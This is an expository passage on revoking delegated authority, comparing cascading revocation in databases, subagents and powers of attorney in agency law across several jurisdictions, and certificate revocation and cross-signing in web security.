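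The separation is useful for the five parties. If the roofer has not yet accepted a job from the site manager, the owner can withdraw the offer without disrupting anyone. A half-finished job is harder to deal with, and a finished one can't be revoked. A role alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because the roofer either belongs to it or doesn't.

Delegates may also keep some of their rights after a revocation. Negrello and Wainer, in *Revogação com Downgrade* ("revocation with downgrade"), propose an algorithm that leaves each person the largest set of rights that the remaining delegation chains support. For example, a roofer whose only remaining authorisation is the office manager's permission to enter the yard would keep that right and lose the rest.

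### Departure and compromise

Cramer and Casini give the usual rule for choosing between the schemes. The permissions an employee granted should stay in place when she moves to another position, but be revoked if she has abused her rights. An honest manager who hires a roofer is exercising the firm's judgement, and her later promotion gives no reason to doubt that decision. If she was dishonest, or someone had stolen her password, the grants may reflect her own aims or the thief's rather than the firm's judgement.

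The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A needless cascade stops work, but the people affected will complain, and the firm can restore their access. A mistaken transfer leaves an intruder's accomplices, who have good reason to keep quiet, with valid permissions in the owner's name. Cascading is therefore the safer choice when the owner is unsure, at least where an interruption would do little harm. In a hospital, a needless cascade could be the more dangerous mistake, because it might keep a nurse from a patient's records.

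A cascade isn't enough to deal with a compromise either. A weak cascade, as in System R, spares anyone who has a second grant, even though that grant may also result from the fraud. Suppose the site manager planted the roofer and then persuaded the office manager to authorise him too. The roofer would keep his authority because the second grant looks independent on paper. A strong revocation would remove him, but it might also remove people whom the office manager had chosen for good reasons.

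After a transfer, someone must still be able to revoke the inherited grants. Where only the grantor may revoke, the noncascading command makes the owner the grantor. A message on a mailing list of OASIS, a standards body, describes a different solution for XACML, a language for writing access policies, in which administrators may revoke any policy they could have created themselves, whoever issued it. When the site manager leaves, her successor can then cancel the roofer's permission because the successor's job includes the power to grant it, and nobody has to rewrite the grantor's name.

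Often the owner doesn't yet know whether A has left or been compromised. The denials proposed by Bertino and colleagues let him postpone the choice of what to do about her right. A denial blocks the right without deleting it, and while it lasts A can't use the right, grant it or revoke it. An accomplice can't restore her access either, because a denial overrides every grant except the table owner's own. C and D can keep working, and the owner can deny either of them if something looks wrong. A's grants stay on record as hers, so after an investigation he can revoke her right with a cascade, transfer her grants to himself, or lift the denial.

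The tool is risky because in this model anyone who has a right with the grant option can deny it to any user except the table's owner. A dishonest site manager could therefore block the office manager first. Bertino and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too permissive and suggest a separate privilege for issuing denials. If the owner revokes the site manager's right with a cascade, the denials that depended on it also disappear, and the office manager gets her access back.

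## Subagents in agency law

A database owner can choose whether to cascade when he revokes a right. In agency law, which lets one person act for another and bind them, whether revocation cascades mostly depends on how the site manager originally engaged the roofer. If she engaged him as her own helper, his authority ends with hers. If she engaged him for the owner, he is the owner's agent, and his authority continues after hers ends.

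India's agency law is in a statute, the Indian Contract Act of 1872, which India Code, the government's online collection of laws, publishes with its worked illustrations. American, English and Singapore agency law comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has condensed the American decisions into numbered rules, and its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the main ones. American courts often follow these rules but don't have to. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, drafts model rules that businesses can choose to apply to their international contracts.

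### Principal, agent and subagent

Under the Restatement, an agency exists when one person (the principal) shows that he wants another (the agent) to act on his behalf and under his control, and the agent agrees. The agent has actual authority for an act if, when she does it, she reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that he wants her to. The law has no table of rights like System R's, so much depends on what each person has heard.

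The Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. The Indian Contract Act defines a subagent as someone the original agent employs and controls in the business of the agency.

An agent usually needs permission to appoint a subagent. According to *Ch.2 Formation and authority of agents, s.2*, a commentary on the UNIDROIT rules, the default in most countries is that an agent may not delegate, because the relationship is a confidential one. The Indian Act forbids an agent to delegate acts that she has expressly or impliedly undertaken to perform herself, unless trade custom allows a subagent or the nature of the business requires one. The Restatement requires the agent to have actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent. UNIDROIT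 (2016) is more permissive and gives every agent implied authority to appoint a subagent for acts "which it is not reasonable to expect the agent to perform itself".

Bonell (2003), in *Authority of Agents*, a draft of the UNIDROIT rules, gives the example of a Chinese museum that tells a London art dealer to buy a particular piece of Greek pottery at a private auction in Germany. The dealer may appoint a German subagent to buy it. If the museum had instead relied on the dealer's expertise to choose the best piece, the dealer would have to make the purchase itself, though a subagent could still ship the piece to China. In SQL, a user who receives a privilege can pass it on only if the grantor adds the grant option. In agency law, permission to delegate is implied when the job calls for it, except for tasks where the principal chose the agent for her own judgement.

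If the site manager had no right to appoint the roofer, the Indian Act makes her the roofer's principal. The roofer doesn't represent the owner and isn't responsible to him, and the owner isn't responsible for what the roofer does. The owner therefore has no authority to withdraw from the roofer, although he may still want the roofer to return his key.

An agent who lacks permission can still bind her principal if she appears to have it, but only if the principal created that appearance. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* states the general rule that an agent cannot bind her principal by vouching for her own authority, and describes an exceptional case, *Kelly v Fraser*. The head of a company's employee benefits division ran the staff pension plan day to day, but only the plan's trustees could decide to accept money from other pension funds. Without their knowledge, the head accepted a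 transfer from an employee's previous scheme and told him that it was now in the plan. The court held the trustees to this statement because they had given the head the job of communicating approvals. By the same reasoning, an owner who always lets his site manager announce which contractors he has approved might find it hard to disown a roofer she announced without asking him.

### Who answers to whom

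Under both the Indian and the American rules, the site manager is responsible to the owner for what a properly appointed roofer does, and the roofer's authorised dealings with outsiders bind the owner. The rules differ on what the roofer owes the owner. Under the Indian rules, the roofer is responsible to the site manager, and to the owner only for fraud or wilful wrong. The Restatement makes the roofer, as a subagent, the agent of both the site manager and the owner.

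An American roofer therefore has to obey the owner's lawful instructions as well as the site manager's. The owner can presumably also end the roofer's authority by telling him so, since that is how a principal revokes any agent's authority. P could not do this directly in PostgreSQL, where only A could revoke the grant that A had made to C. Under the Indian Act, the sub-agent works under the agent's control, so the owner's clearer way to remove the roofer is to instruct or dismiss the site manager.

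### Does the subagent's authority end with the agent's?

Under section 210 of the Indian Contract Act, terminating an agent's authority also terminates "the authority of all sub-agents appointed by him". This is subject to the Act's other rules on termination, including section 208, under which an agent's authority does not end, as far as the agent is concerned, until he knows of the termination. Together, the two sections make revocation cascade from agent to sub-agent, taking effect for each person when he learns of it.

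One of the Act's illustrations covers the time before notice of a revocation arrives. A principal asks an agent to sell goods for a five per cent commission, then revokes the authority by letter. While the letter is on its way, the agent sells the goods for 100 rupees. The sale binds the principal, and the agent earns his five rupees. Likewise, if the owner dismisses the site manager on Monday and the roofer hears on Thursday, the owner should be bound by the roofer's Wednesday order for timber. Software designers treat this kind of delay as a fault and try to shorten it. The Act allows for the delay and puts the risk on the principal. The owner therefore has good reason to ring the roofer himself, since a dismissed manager may not pass the message on.

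The Restatement has no counterpart to section 210. Its list of events that end actual authority includes death, loss of capacity, agreement, changed circumstances, revocation and renunciation, but not the end of the appointing agent's authority. American law therefore has to rely on the rule on changed circumstances, under which an agent's authority ends when he should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to his acting. A roofer who learns that the owner has dismissed the manager he was helping should normally draw that conclusion.

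He won't always have to. If the owner walks past the scaffolding the next morning and tells him to hurry up before the rain, the roofer can reasonably believe the owner wants him to carry on. An Indian roofer would probably be safe too, but for a different reason. Section 210 ends the authority he had through the manager, and the owner's remark gives him a new, implied authority directly from the owner.

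UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2* limits its rules to dealings with outsiders and leaves the relation between principal and agent to their contract and national law. The rules can therefore determine whether a roofer's order binds the owner, but not whether the roofer wronged anyone by placing it. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Authority of Agents* describes the same separation in the Principles of European Contract Law, another set of model rules, whereas the English idea of agency covers both relations.

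Bonell explains that a subagent's act binds the principal only if it falls within both the principal's grant to the agent and the agent's grant to the subagent. Once the owner has dismissed the site manager, nothing the roofer does can fall within the owner's grant to her, so his orders should no longer bind the owner. They still do if the outsider he deals with neither knew nor ought to have known of the termination, according to the wording reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. If a timber merchant deals only with the roofer and has never heard of the site manager, it's unclear whether this exception depends on the merchant's knowledge that her authority has ended or that the roofer's has.

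Under Singapore law, as Singapore Law Watch summarises it, an agency ends when the agent is given notice, or when the principal dies or loses mental capacity. The summary gives no separate rule for sub-agents. The principle that nobody can give what they do not have would lead to the same cascade there, but an argument from principle carries less weight than a statutory rule.

### The owner's own agents

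Under section 194 of the Indian Act, if a principal expressly or impliedly authorises an agent to name another person to act for the principal, the person named is the principal's own agent for that part of the business, not a subagent. Lawyers often call such a person a substituted agent. In the Act's illustration, a landowner tells his solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer the solicitor names is the landowner's agent. If the landowner changes solicitors before the sale, section 210 doesn't end the auctioneer's authority, because that authority didn't come from the solicitor. American lawyers call two agents of the same principal coagents, even if one hired the other.

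Noncascading revocation in a database has a similar result, because the database rewrites A's grants in P's name when P revokes A's authority. Agency law doesn't need this step because the appointment was the principal's from the beginning.

The appointing agent also carries less responsibility for a substituted agent. She must choose him as carefully as a person of ordinary prudence would in her own affairs, and if she does, she isn't liable for his mistakes. In one illustration, a merchant asked to buy a ship employs a surveyor of good reputation, who carelessly picks an unseaworthy one. The ship is lost, and only the surveyor is liable to the buyer. A site manager therefore has a reason to say that she named the roofer for the owner, and an owner who wants to hold her liable has a reason to say that the roofer was her helper. But if the roofer was her helper, his authority ends when the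 owner dismisses her, even if the owner still wants him to finish the roof.

Companies depend on this distinction whenever a manager leaves. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a contract that an agent openly makes within her authority binds the principal and the other party directly, and creates no legal relation between that party and the agent. When a personnel manager hires a clerk, the clerk's contract is therefore with the company. It continues if the manager resigns, dies or is dismissed for theft, although after a theft the company may want to review her hires. The company may even be bound by a hiring that the manager had no authority to make. In an example from UNIDROIT, a board lets its managing director do everything except hire and dismiss employees, but he hires an accountant for a foreign branch. The company is bound by the contract because the accountant could reasonably believe that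 a managing director has the power to hire.

Suppose the owner of a block of flats has always employed a caretaker through his own building manager, then switches to a management company. The company employs and supervises its own caretaker, who orders small repairs on the owner's account. This caretaker fits both definitions of a subagent. If the owner ends the company's contract, the caretaker can no longer order repairs for that building, even though he still works for the company. The previous caretaker may have done the same work, but he would have kept his authority when the building manager left. The difference depends on who controls the caretaker and who is responsible for him, which can't be determined from his job title.

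### Death, incapacity and broken promises

Under the Indian Act, an agency ends if either the principal or the agent dies or becomes of unsound mind. Section 210 ends a subagent's authority when the agent's authority ends for any reason. If the site manager dies, the roofer she appointed loses his authority once he hears of her death, just as he would if he heard she had been dismissed. The owner may then have to reappoint him, even if satisfied with his work.

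The Restatement reaches this result more easily than it does for dismissal. A subagent is an agent of the person who appointed him, so the site manager is one of the roofer's principals. An individual principal's death ends an agent's actual authority when the agent has notice of it. A principal's loss of capacity also ends that authority, but only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. If the agent is a company, its authority normally ends when it begins winding up.

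When the principal at the top of the chain dies, his affairs may still need attention. The Indian Act requires an agent whose principal has died or become insane to take all reasonable steps to protect the interests entrusted to her. Under UNIDROIT's rule, an agent remains authorised after any termination to do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. Bonell gives the example of an agent who has just bought perishable goods when he hears that his principal has died, and who may resell them or put them in a suitable warehouse. By the same reasoning, a roofer who has stripped half a roof when he hears of the owner's death could cover it with a tarpaulin but not tile it.

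English courts have been harsher on agents who did not know that their authority had ended. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a lawsuit for a client who, unknown to them, had been certified insane before the suit began. The Court of Appeal held that his insanity had ended their authority and that they had impliedly promised the other side they had it, so it ordered them to pay the other side's costs. Singapore Law Watch cites the case for the rule that an outsider can claim damages from an agent who lacked authority. It also cites a later Singapore case, *Chu Said Thong v Vision Law LLC*, for holding the agent liable even if he acted carefully and in good faith. People at the bottom of a chain are most exposed to this rule, because they're usually the last to hear that authority has ended. Under the Indian and American rules on notice, the solicitors would have kept their authority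 until they learned of the insanity.

A principal who promised to keep an agent for a fixed time can still revoke her authority early. Under the Restatement, the revocation takes effect when she has notice of it, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. Singapore courts rarely force a principal to keep an agent on, so she has to claim damages for the broken promise. The Indian Act gives her compensation if the principal ended a fixed-term agency without sufficient cause, and also makes him pay for any damage that results from not giving reasonable notice. Revocation therefore cascades even when it is wrongful. The roofer loses his authority through a breach he had no part in, and any claim he has for lost work is more likely to be against the site manager who engaged him than against the owner.

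A principal cannot always revoke an agent's authority. Under the Indian Act, a landowner who authorises a creditor to sell the land and recover the debt from the price cannot revoke that authority, and the landowner's death or insanity does not end it. The American equivalent, a power given as security, normally survives the same events until someone pays the debt or the creditor gives up the power. If such a creditor appoints a subagent to run the sale, the subagent's authority should survive these events too, since it ends only if the creditor's does.

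The Indian Act also limits revocation once an agent has acted on his authority. For example, an agent may have authority to buy 1,000 bales of cotton and pay for them with the principal's money that he holds. If he buys the cotton in his own name and so becomes personally liable for the price, the principal can no longer revoke his authority to pay. If he buys it in the principal's name without becoming liable, the principal still can. System R's REVOKE restores the records to what they would have been if the grant had never existed, whereas revocation in agency law ends authority only from some point onward and leaves commitments already made under it in place.

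Under the Indian Act, a dismissed agent may also keep goods and papers that she received for the principal until he has paid her commission and expenses, unless their contract rules this out. If an owner ends the site manager's authority while he still owes her money, she may therefore have a lawful reason not to return the drawings.

### The five parties in India and America

In the five-party example, P now dismisses A, the site manager. Assuming that everyone who delegated had permission to do so, the rules lead to these results:

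| Party | Indian Contract Act | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ends when she learns of it | Ends when she has notice |
| C, if only A had engaged him | Ends when he learns of it | Ends when he should conclude that P no longer wants him to act |
| C, with B's appointment too | Continues for the work B gave him | Continues while he can reasonably believe that P wants him to act |
| C, if A named him as P's own agent | Continues | Continues |
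| D, as C's subagent | Depends on which job C engaged D for | Continues while D can reasonably believe that P wants the work |

The Indian entries for C and D involve some interpretation. Section 210 ends the authority of "all" sub-agents whom A appointed. Read very literally, this could include the authority C got from B. That would be over-revocation, and it would make little sense for A's dismissal to cancel an appointment B made under B's own authority. The better reading is that C loses only the authority that came through A. But the Act has no rule for a person appointed by two agents, so a court would have to settle the point.

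D isn't a sub-agent of A, who never appointed D. To reach D, a court would have to apply section 210 a second time, treating C as the agent and D as the sub-agent, and then ask which job the scaffolding was for. D's authority continues if B also wanted the roof done, but ends if C hired D for an extension that only A had ordered. Unlike in System R, the order of events doesn't affect the outcome for D. Even if B appointed C after C had hired D, D's authority continues as long as C keeps D on for B's job.

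Under the American test, a person can lack authority that a database would preserve. Suppose A took bribes from C and then persuaded B, who was unaware of them, to appoint C as well. C appears to have independent support, so a weak cascade in a database would leave him in place. Under the Restatement, C has actual authority only if he reasonably believes that P wants him to act, and he can hardly believe that when he knows he got onto the site by bribery. D, who knew nothing of the bribes, could still have authority to finish the scaffolding until told to stop.

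The outcome is less certain if A and B engaged C together in a single appointment. The Restatement lets two or more people appoint an agent jointly, as coprincipals, but it has no express rule for when one of them drops out. A court would probably ask whether P had required both managers to approve each contractor.

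## Powers of attorney and notice to third parties

In agency law, whether the roofer can go on acting after the site manager's dismissal depends largely on what he has heard. Outsiders who deal with the firm may have heard nothing, and they often have a document to rely on. A power of attorney is a written record in which one person (the principal, or in Britain the donor) authorises another (the attorney) to act in his place. Suppose the owner signs one that lets the site manager run the firm's bank account. She shows it to the bank, which keeps a copy and pays out on her signature. If he later ends her authority by letter, the document still names her and has his signature, and the bank cannot tell from it that her authority has ended.

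Taking back the original document may not help, because the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for American states to adopt, generally gives a photocopy or electronic copy the same effect as the original. Under the Act, a power doesn't lapse with age, and a later power cancels an earlier one only if it expressly revokes it. If an owner gives the office manager a new power over the same account without expressly revoking the old one, both attorneys have authority over the account, even if the owner thought the new power replaced the old one.

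### What an outsider may still believe

The firm was bound by the order that the site manager placed after her dismissal because she still had apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, apparent authority lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised.

Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives the example of a collector who asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a Sheraton table at an auction in Hobart, and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, he finds a similar table in Melbourne and withdraws the instruction. The friend bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector has to pay, because he never told the auctioneers that he had withdrawn the instruction. Higgins prefers to say that the friend still had a power, and to keep the word "authority" for what the collector had actually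 allowed.

A letter to the auctioneers would have ended that power. An outsider can also learn enough from other sources, such as a newspaper report that the site manager has been arrested for stealing from the firm. But notifying one outsider doesn't inform the others. When the outsiders are a bank and two regular suppliers, the owner can ring all three. A power of attorney makes this harder, because the site manager can show it to people the owner doesn't know about and so can't notify.

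According to Singapore Law Watch, apparent authority lets an outsider hold the principal to the bargain, but it doesn't let the principal enforce the bargain against the outsider. To do that, the principal has to ratify the whole bargain within a reasonable time. So if the dismissed manager buys timber and the price then rises, the owner may be able to keep the timber at the old price by ratifying the purchase.

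### Knowledge at the counter

Statutes on powers of attorney tend to replace a test of reasonableness with a test of knowledge. Under section 110 of the American Act, a revocation has no effect against an attorney or third party who acts in good faith "without actual knowledge of the termination", and their acts bind the principal. Good faith here means only honesty, so a careless clerk can be protected. Utah kept this rule in the version that took effect in September 2024.

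Section 119 also protects anyone who accepts an acknowledged power, meaning one whose signature a notary appears to have verified. The bank doesn't have to investigate, but it may ask the attorney to certify, under penalty of perjury, that her authority continues, and rely on her answer. California goes further. According to Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4305*, the attorney's affidavit that she knew of no termination is conclusive proof in favour of those who rely on it in good faith. A bank that does so is therefore protected even if a dismissed manager lied in the affidavit.

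The same section has a rule for organisations. A bank lacks actual knowledge if the employee who handles the transaction lacks it. Suppose the owner writes to head office on Monday, and on Tuesday a clerk who hasn't seen the letter pays the site manager £5,000. Under section 119 the bank didn't know. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang, a relay confirmed revocations that its gateways never received, and head office is in much the same position. The owner should tell the branch as well, and keep a record of whom he told. (Other banking law prevails over the Act where the two conflict, so he may have a better claim elsewhere.)

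Banks also face a penalty for being too cautious. Under section 120, a bank has seven business days to accept an acknowledged power or ask for a certificate, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the other side's legal fees. States can limit this duty to powers on the official form. A bank may refuse if it knows or honestly believes that the authority has ended. The drafters cite a 2002 survey in which 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting powers accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The duty is meant to reduce unjustified refusals, but it also lengthens the period in which a revoked power can still be used.

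Section 5 of Britain's *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* protects attorneys and third parties separately. If an attorney doesn't know that the power has ended, the revocation doesn't make them liable to the donor or anyone else. If a third party deals with the attorney without knowing that the power has ended, the transaction is as valid, in the third party's favour, as if the power still existed. Anyone who knows of an event that ends the power, such as the donor's death, counts as knowing that it has ended.

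The Act also protects later buyers. Suppose the attorney sells a flat to Jones, who resells it to Smith. Smith can't easily find out whether Jones knew of the revocation, so the Act conclusively presumes that he didn't if his purchase was completed within twelve months of the power coming into operation, or if he formally declares that he didn't know no later than three months after Smith's purchase. BCLI's *Termination of Agencies*, a law-reform report, criticises a protective statute that did nothing for people in Smith's position.

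### Recalling the document

German law gives more weight to the document itself. Under section 168 of the German Civil Code (the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB), authority ends with the relationship it was granted for, and the principal can usually revoke it sooner. An outsider's protection depends on how he learned of the authority. If the principal told him directly, the authority remains in force towards him until the principal notifies him that it has ended, according to Lexmea's *§ 170 BGB*. If the principal gave the attorney a document and she shows it to an outsider, section 172 preserves her power to bind the principal until she returns the document or the principal declares it void. Section 173, as printed in *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (1956), removes the protection from an outsider who knows, or ought to know, that the authority has ended.

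It is therefore worth getting the paper back, and the attorney has no right to keep it. (In India, by contrast, a dismissed agent may keep the principal's papers until he pays her.) If she refuses to return it or has lost it, section 176, in LawEuro's translation, lets the principal declare the document invalid by public notice, under the rules for serving a summons by publication. The principal makes the declaration himself, and a court only authorises its publication. The declaration takes effect a month after the last notice appears. Until then, an honest outsider can still rely on the document, and the principal bears any loss. Afterwards, even an outsider who never saw the notice can no longer rely on it, whereas most of the other rules depend on what the outsider has learned.

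The German rules assume that there is one document to recall. Under section 174, the recipient of a one-sided declaration from an attorney, such as a notice ending a contract, can reject it at once if the attorney doesn't produce her document, unless the principal had already told the recipient of her authority. Cross Channel Lawyers warn foreign lawyers that the attorney needs the original signed in ink. If Germany had a rule like the American one on photocopies, there would be little point in returning the original.

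### Drew v Nunn and Yonge v Toynbee

Two English cases concern principals who became insane, and so could not have warned anyone.

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had let a tradesman understand that his wife could order goods on credit. The husband later became insane, and while he was in a mental home, she ordered boots and shoes and didn't pay for them. When he recovered, the tradesman sued him. The Court of Appeal made the husband pay, but according to Higgins its three judges gave three different reasons. Brett thought that insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must suffer, the loss falls on the one whose representation caused it. Cotton thought the husband remained liable until the tradesman had notice, whether or not the authority had ended. Bramwell thought that insanity short of dementia hadn't ended it. The wife couldn't be liable because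 married women could not then bind themselves by contract.

In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the Court of Appeal made solicitors pay the costs of a lawsuit they had defended for a client without knowing he was insane. The client had named them as his solicitors in a letter to the other side about a defamation claim. They accepted the writ and filed a defence before they learned of his condition, and then told the other side. The lower courts had struck out the proceedings without making the solicitors pay, and one of the three appeal judges agreed only reluctantly to make them pay.

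The principal bore the loss in the first case and the agents bore it in the second, though the outsider didn't know of the insanity in either case. Some textbooks explain the difference by saying that Nunn had held his wife out as his agent. Higgins finds this unconvincing, because Toynbee had announced his solicitors in writing, which is a clearer representation than anything Nunn did. He suggests looking at what the insane man could have done in person. An insane person could make a binding contract if the other party was unaware of his condition, but he couldn't defend a lawsuit until the court had appointed someone to act for him. On this view, the agent's power ends only if the outsider knows of the insanity or if the principal couldn't have done the act himself. This is Higgins's proposal, and the judgments don't agree on a rule.

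Section 5 of the 1971 Act would now protect an attorney from a claim like the one in *Yonge* if they did not know the power had been revoked, but the section covers only people who act under a power of attorney. Other agents are still subject to the older rule, as the Singapore decision in *Chu Said Thong* shows.

### Durable powers, delegates and successors

A durable power continues after the principal loses capacity. Under the American Act every power is durable unless it expressly provides otherwise, because the drafters assumed that most people want their attorney to keep acting if they lose capacity. This removes the difficulty in *Drew*, but the person entitled to revoke may no longer be able to. The Act therefore lets relatives, carers, public agencies and banks asked to accept the power ask a court to review the attorney's conduct. A guardian appointed later can no longer cancel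 the power on his own, as he could under the 1979 Act that this one replaced. If the attorney is the principal's spouse, filing for divorce ends her authority unless the power provides otherwise.

An attorney may delegate her authority only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. If she chooses and monitors the delegate with care, she isn't liable for his mistakes, whereas an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible for the subagent's conduct. The Act treats a delegate as an agent in his own right, so he is protected until he himself knows that the authority has ended.

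In the five-party example, suppose one document names A and B as coagents, who by default may each act alone, and allows both to delegate. P can revoke only A's authority or the whole power, which ends everyone's authority under it. If he revokes only A's, the power survives because B can still act under it. C keeps his authority through B's delegation, and D keeps his if C was allowed to delegate. If only A had delegated to C, the Act has no express rule for C, and his authority depends on whether general agency law treats him as A's helper or as P's own agent.

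The power of attorney names both A and B and remains valid for B, so even after A loses her authority, she can show her copy to a stranger who has no reason to doubt it. P would do better to revoke the old power and sign a new one that names only B. A's old copy could still deceive a stranger, but nobody could then legitimately use it, so P could tell the bank to refuse it from anyone.

A principal can also name successors, who take over with the same authority once the earlier attorneys no longer serve. A successor's authority comes from the principal, so it doesn't end when A's does. But the power of attorney may let A choose her own successor. If she was dishonest, revoking only her authority might put her accomplice in office, much as a revocation that doesn't cascade leaves an accomplice's database access in place. The principal can avoid this by revoking the whole power of attorney.

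### Registers

The rules so far depend on whether the outsider learns of the revocation. A public register lets the outsider check. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney, the kind that survives incapacity, has no effect until an official called the Public Guardian has registered it. A bank can request a search of the register or use a code from the attorney to look up the power online, so it doesn't have to rely on a genuine-looking document alone.

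A register may not yet show a revocation made that morning, though. Section 5 of the 1971 Act still applies to lasting powers, and its effect depends on what the third party knew. The section does not treat him as knowing about an entry just because he could have looked it up.

Registration can make revocation slower. Some enduring powers of attorney, which lasting powers replaced, are still in use. The 1985 statute on *Enduring powers of attorney* suspended most of the attorney's authority when the donor lost capacity, until the court registered the document. According to MyLawyer's *How to revoke a power of attorney*, a donor can revoke an enduring power freely before registration, but afterwards needs the Court of Protection to confirm the revocation. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a third party, such as a bank, that hears from the donor that she has dismissed her attorney doesn't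 count as knowing that the power has ended, so it can go on dealing with him until it learns that the court has confirmed the revocation. This presumably protects a confused donor whose relatives press her to dismiss an honest attorney, but it also gives a dishonest attorney more time to steal from her.

### Who bears the loss

Under section 5 of the 1971 Act, together with the general rule that an agent who exceeds her authority must make good the principal's loss, the result depends on who knew:

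| Who knew that A's authority had ended | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor the outsider | P |
| A only | P towards the outsider, but P can claim it back from A |
| The outsider only | The outsider |
| Both | The outsider, who can't claim that A misled him |

These rules do not limit how long the stale window lasts, but they decide in advance who pays for what happens in it. That gives P a reason to tell people quickly, since an outsider who has been told can no longer make him pay for what A does next. It usually makes sense to give P this incentive, because he chose A and is the first to know that he has changed his mind. This justification is weaker in *Drew v Nunn*, because the husband could not have warned anybody.

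The second row is often worse for P than it looks, because his claim against A is worth only what she still has, and she may have spent any money she stole. Compensation is also a poor substitute for P's house if A has sold it.

The principal is ultimately liable because he signed something. If the signature on the power is forged, the American Act's drafters note that a sale of land under it is void, and even an honest buyer gets no title.

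## Revoking certificates and certificate authorities

A bank clerk who doubts a power of attorney can search a register or call someone. A web browser has to decide whether to trust a site every time it connects, usually in well under a tenth of a second, and it relies on the site's certificate. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report on a break-in at a Dutch company that issued certificates, explains that a certificate uses a digital signature to bind a public key to the identity of a system or website. The site keeps a matching private key secret. Only someone with the private key can make a signature, and anyone can check it with the public key.

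The company that signs the certificate is a certificate authority. Its job is to check that whoever asks for a certificate controls the site's address. Browser makers ship their software with a list of root certificates from the authorities they trust. An authority normally keeps its root key locked away and uses it only to sign certificates for intermediates, which then sign certificates for sites. The delegation chain therefore runs from the browser maker to the root authority, then to the intermediate, and then to the site.

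### The path a browser checks

Before it trusts a site, the browser goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the site's certificate names the address the user asked for, and finds a certificate for the authority that signed it. It then finds the certificate of whoever signed that one, and so on until it reaches a root on its list.
2. It checks each signature against the public key in the certificate above.
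3. It checks that every certificate on the path is within its dates, and that each one above the site's own allows its holder to sign others.
4. It looks for a revocation of any certificate on the path.

Revocation cascades among certificates without any message to the delegates. If a browser maker removes a root from its list, every site that depends on that root fails the check on the next visit, although its own certificate hasn't changed and the site's owner may have heard nothing. A connection already open can continue, like a running transaction in System R. Zhang and colleagues' lazy revocation of roles works the same way, except that their system checks the path when a user activates a role.

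An authority can also limit how far a chain extends. If an intermediate's certificate has a path length limit of zero, the intermediate can sign certificates for sites but can't create further intermediates.

### Cross-signing and the five parties

In the five-party example, let P be a browser maker, A and B two root authorities on its list, C an intermediate and D a website. A and B each sign a certificate for C's key, which is called cross-signing. C therefore has two certificates with the same name and key but different signers. D's certificate names C as its issuer and carries a signature from C's key, so a browser can verify it with either of C's certificates.

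P then removes A from its list. The browser can no longer use the path through A, but it can go from D to C to B, and B is still on the list, so D keeps its authority. The order in which B signed C's certificate and C signed D's doesn't matter, because the browser checks only whether a valid path exists now. In System R, D could lose its right because of the order of the grants.

D may still have to change a file on its server. A site normally sends the intermediate's certificate along with its own. If D sends only the version A signed, a browser without a copy of the version B signed may not find the surviving path, and would then reject D's certificate despite D's independent support.

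A new authority isn't yet on the lists in older phones and computers, but if an established authority cross-signs it, those devices accept its sites at once. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, got started quickly this way, as Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld (2020) note in *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*. They also found that cross-signing can leave valid paths in place after a revocation. This worries them most for non-browser software, which often trusts every authority certificate it has and ignores revocations.

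If A closes down, the second path keeps D online, which is the right result because C has done nothing wrong. But if a thief has C's key, the thief can keep using B's certificate for C after A revokes its own. To stop the thief, B must also revoke its certificate for C, or P must block C by name.

### How a browser learns of a revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the certificates that an authority has revoked. A browser can download the list and look for a certificate's serial number, but the lists are far too large for this to be routine. Mozilla's article *CRLite* reports about three thousand active lists totaling 300 megabytes, which a browser would have to download repeatedly.

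The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a query about a single certificate. According to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), the browser sends the query to a server, which returns a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The authority usually runs the server, so a site can become unreachable if browsers require a response and the server is down.

According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), most browsers therefore generally go ahead with the connection if the OCSP server can't be reached, a policy known as soft-fail. This lets users reach sites when the server is down, but it does little against someone who has stolen a site's key. To pose as the site, the thief normally has to control the victim's connection to it, for example by running the wireless network in a café, so he can usually block the OCSP request too. The browser then assumes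 that the server is down and accepts the revoked certificate.

A site can spare browsers a separate OCSP query by obtaining a recent OCSP response itself and sending it with its certificate, which is called stapling. A thief with the site's stolen key would leave the response out. To prevent this, a site owner could request a certificate marked "Must-Staple", which tells browsers to refuse it if no response is attached. Few owners did. *Ending OCSP*, from ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that they were a very small percentage of Let's Encrypt's subscribers.

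Browser makers can also collect revocations themselves and push them to users. Google does this for Chrome with lists called CRLSets, whose entries it selects by hand. Mozilla found that recent CRLSets held about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or about 1%. That share would be enough if Google could pick out the dangerous revocations, but Mozilla doubts that anybody can. About half of all revocations come without a reason, and authorities often use the reason codes ambiguously. A browser maker reading the lists therefore can't tell whether a certificate was revoked because its key was stolen or because its owner changed supplier.

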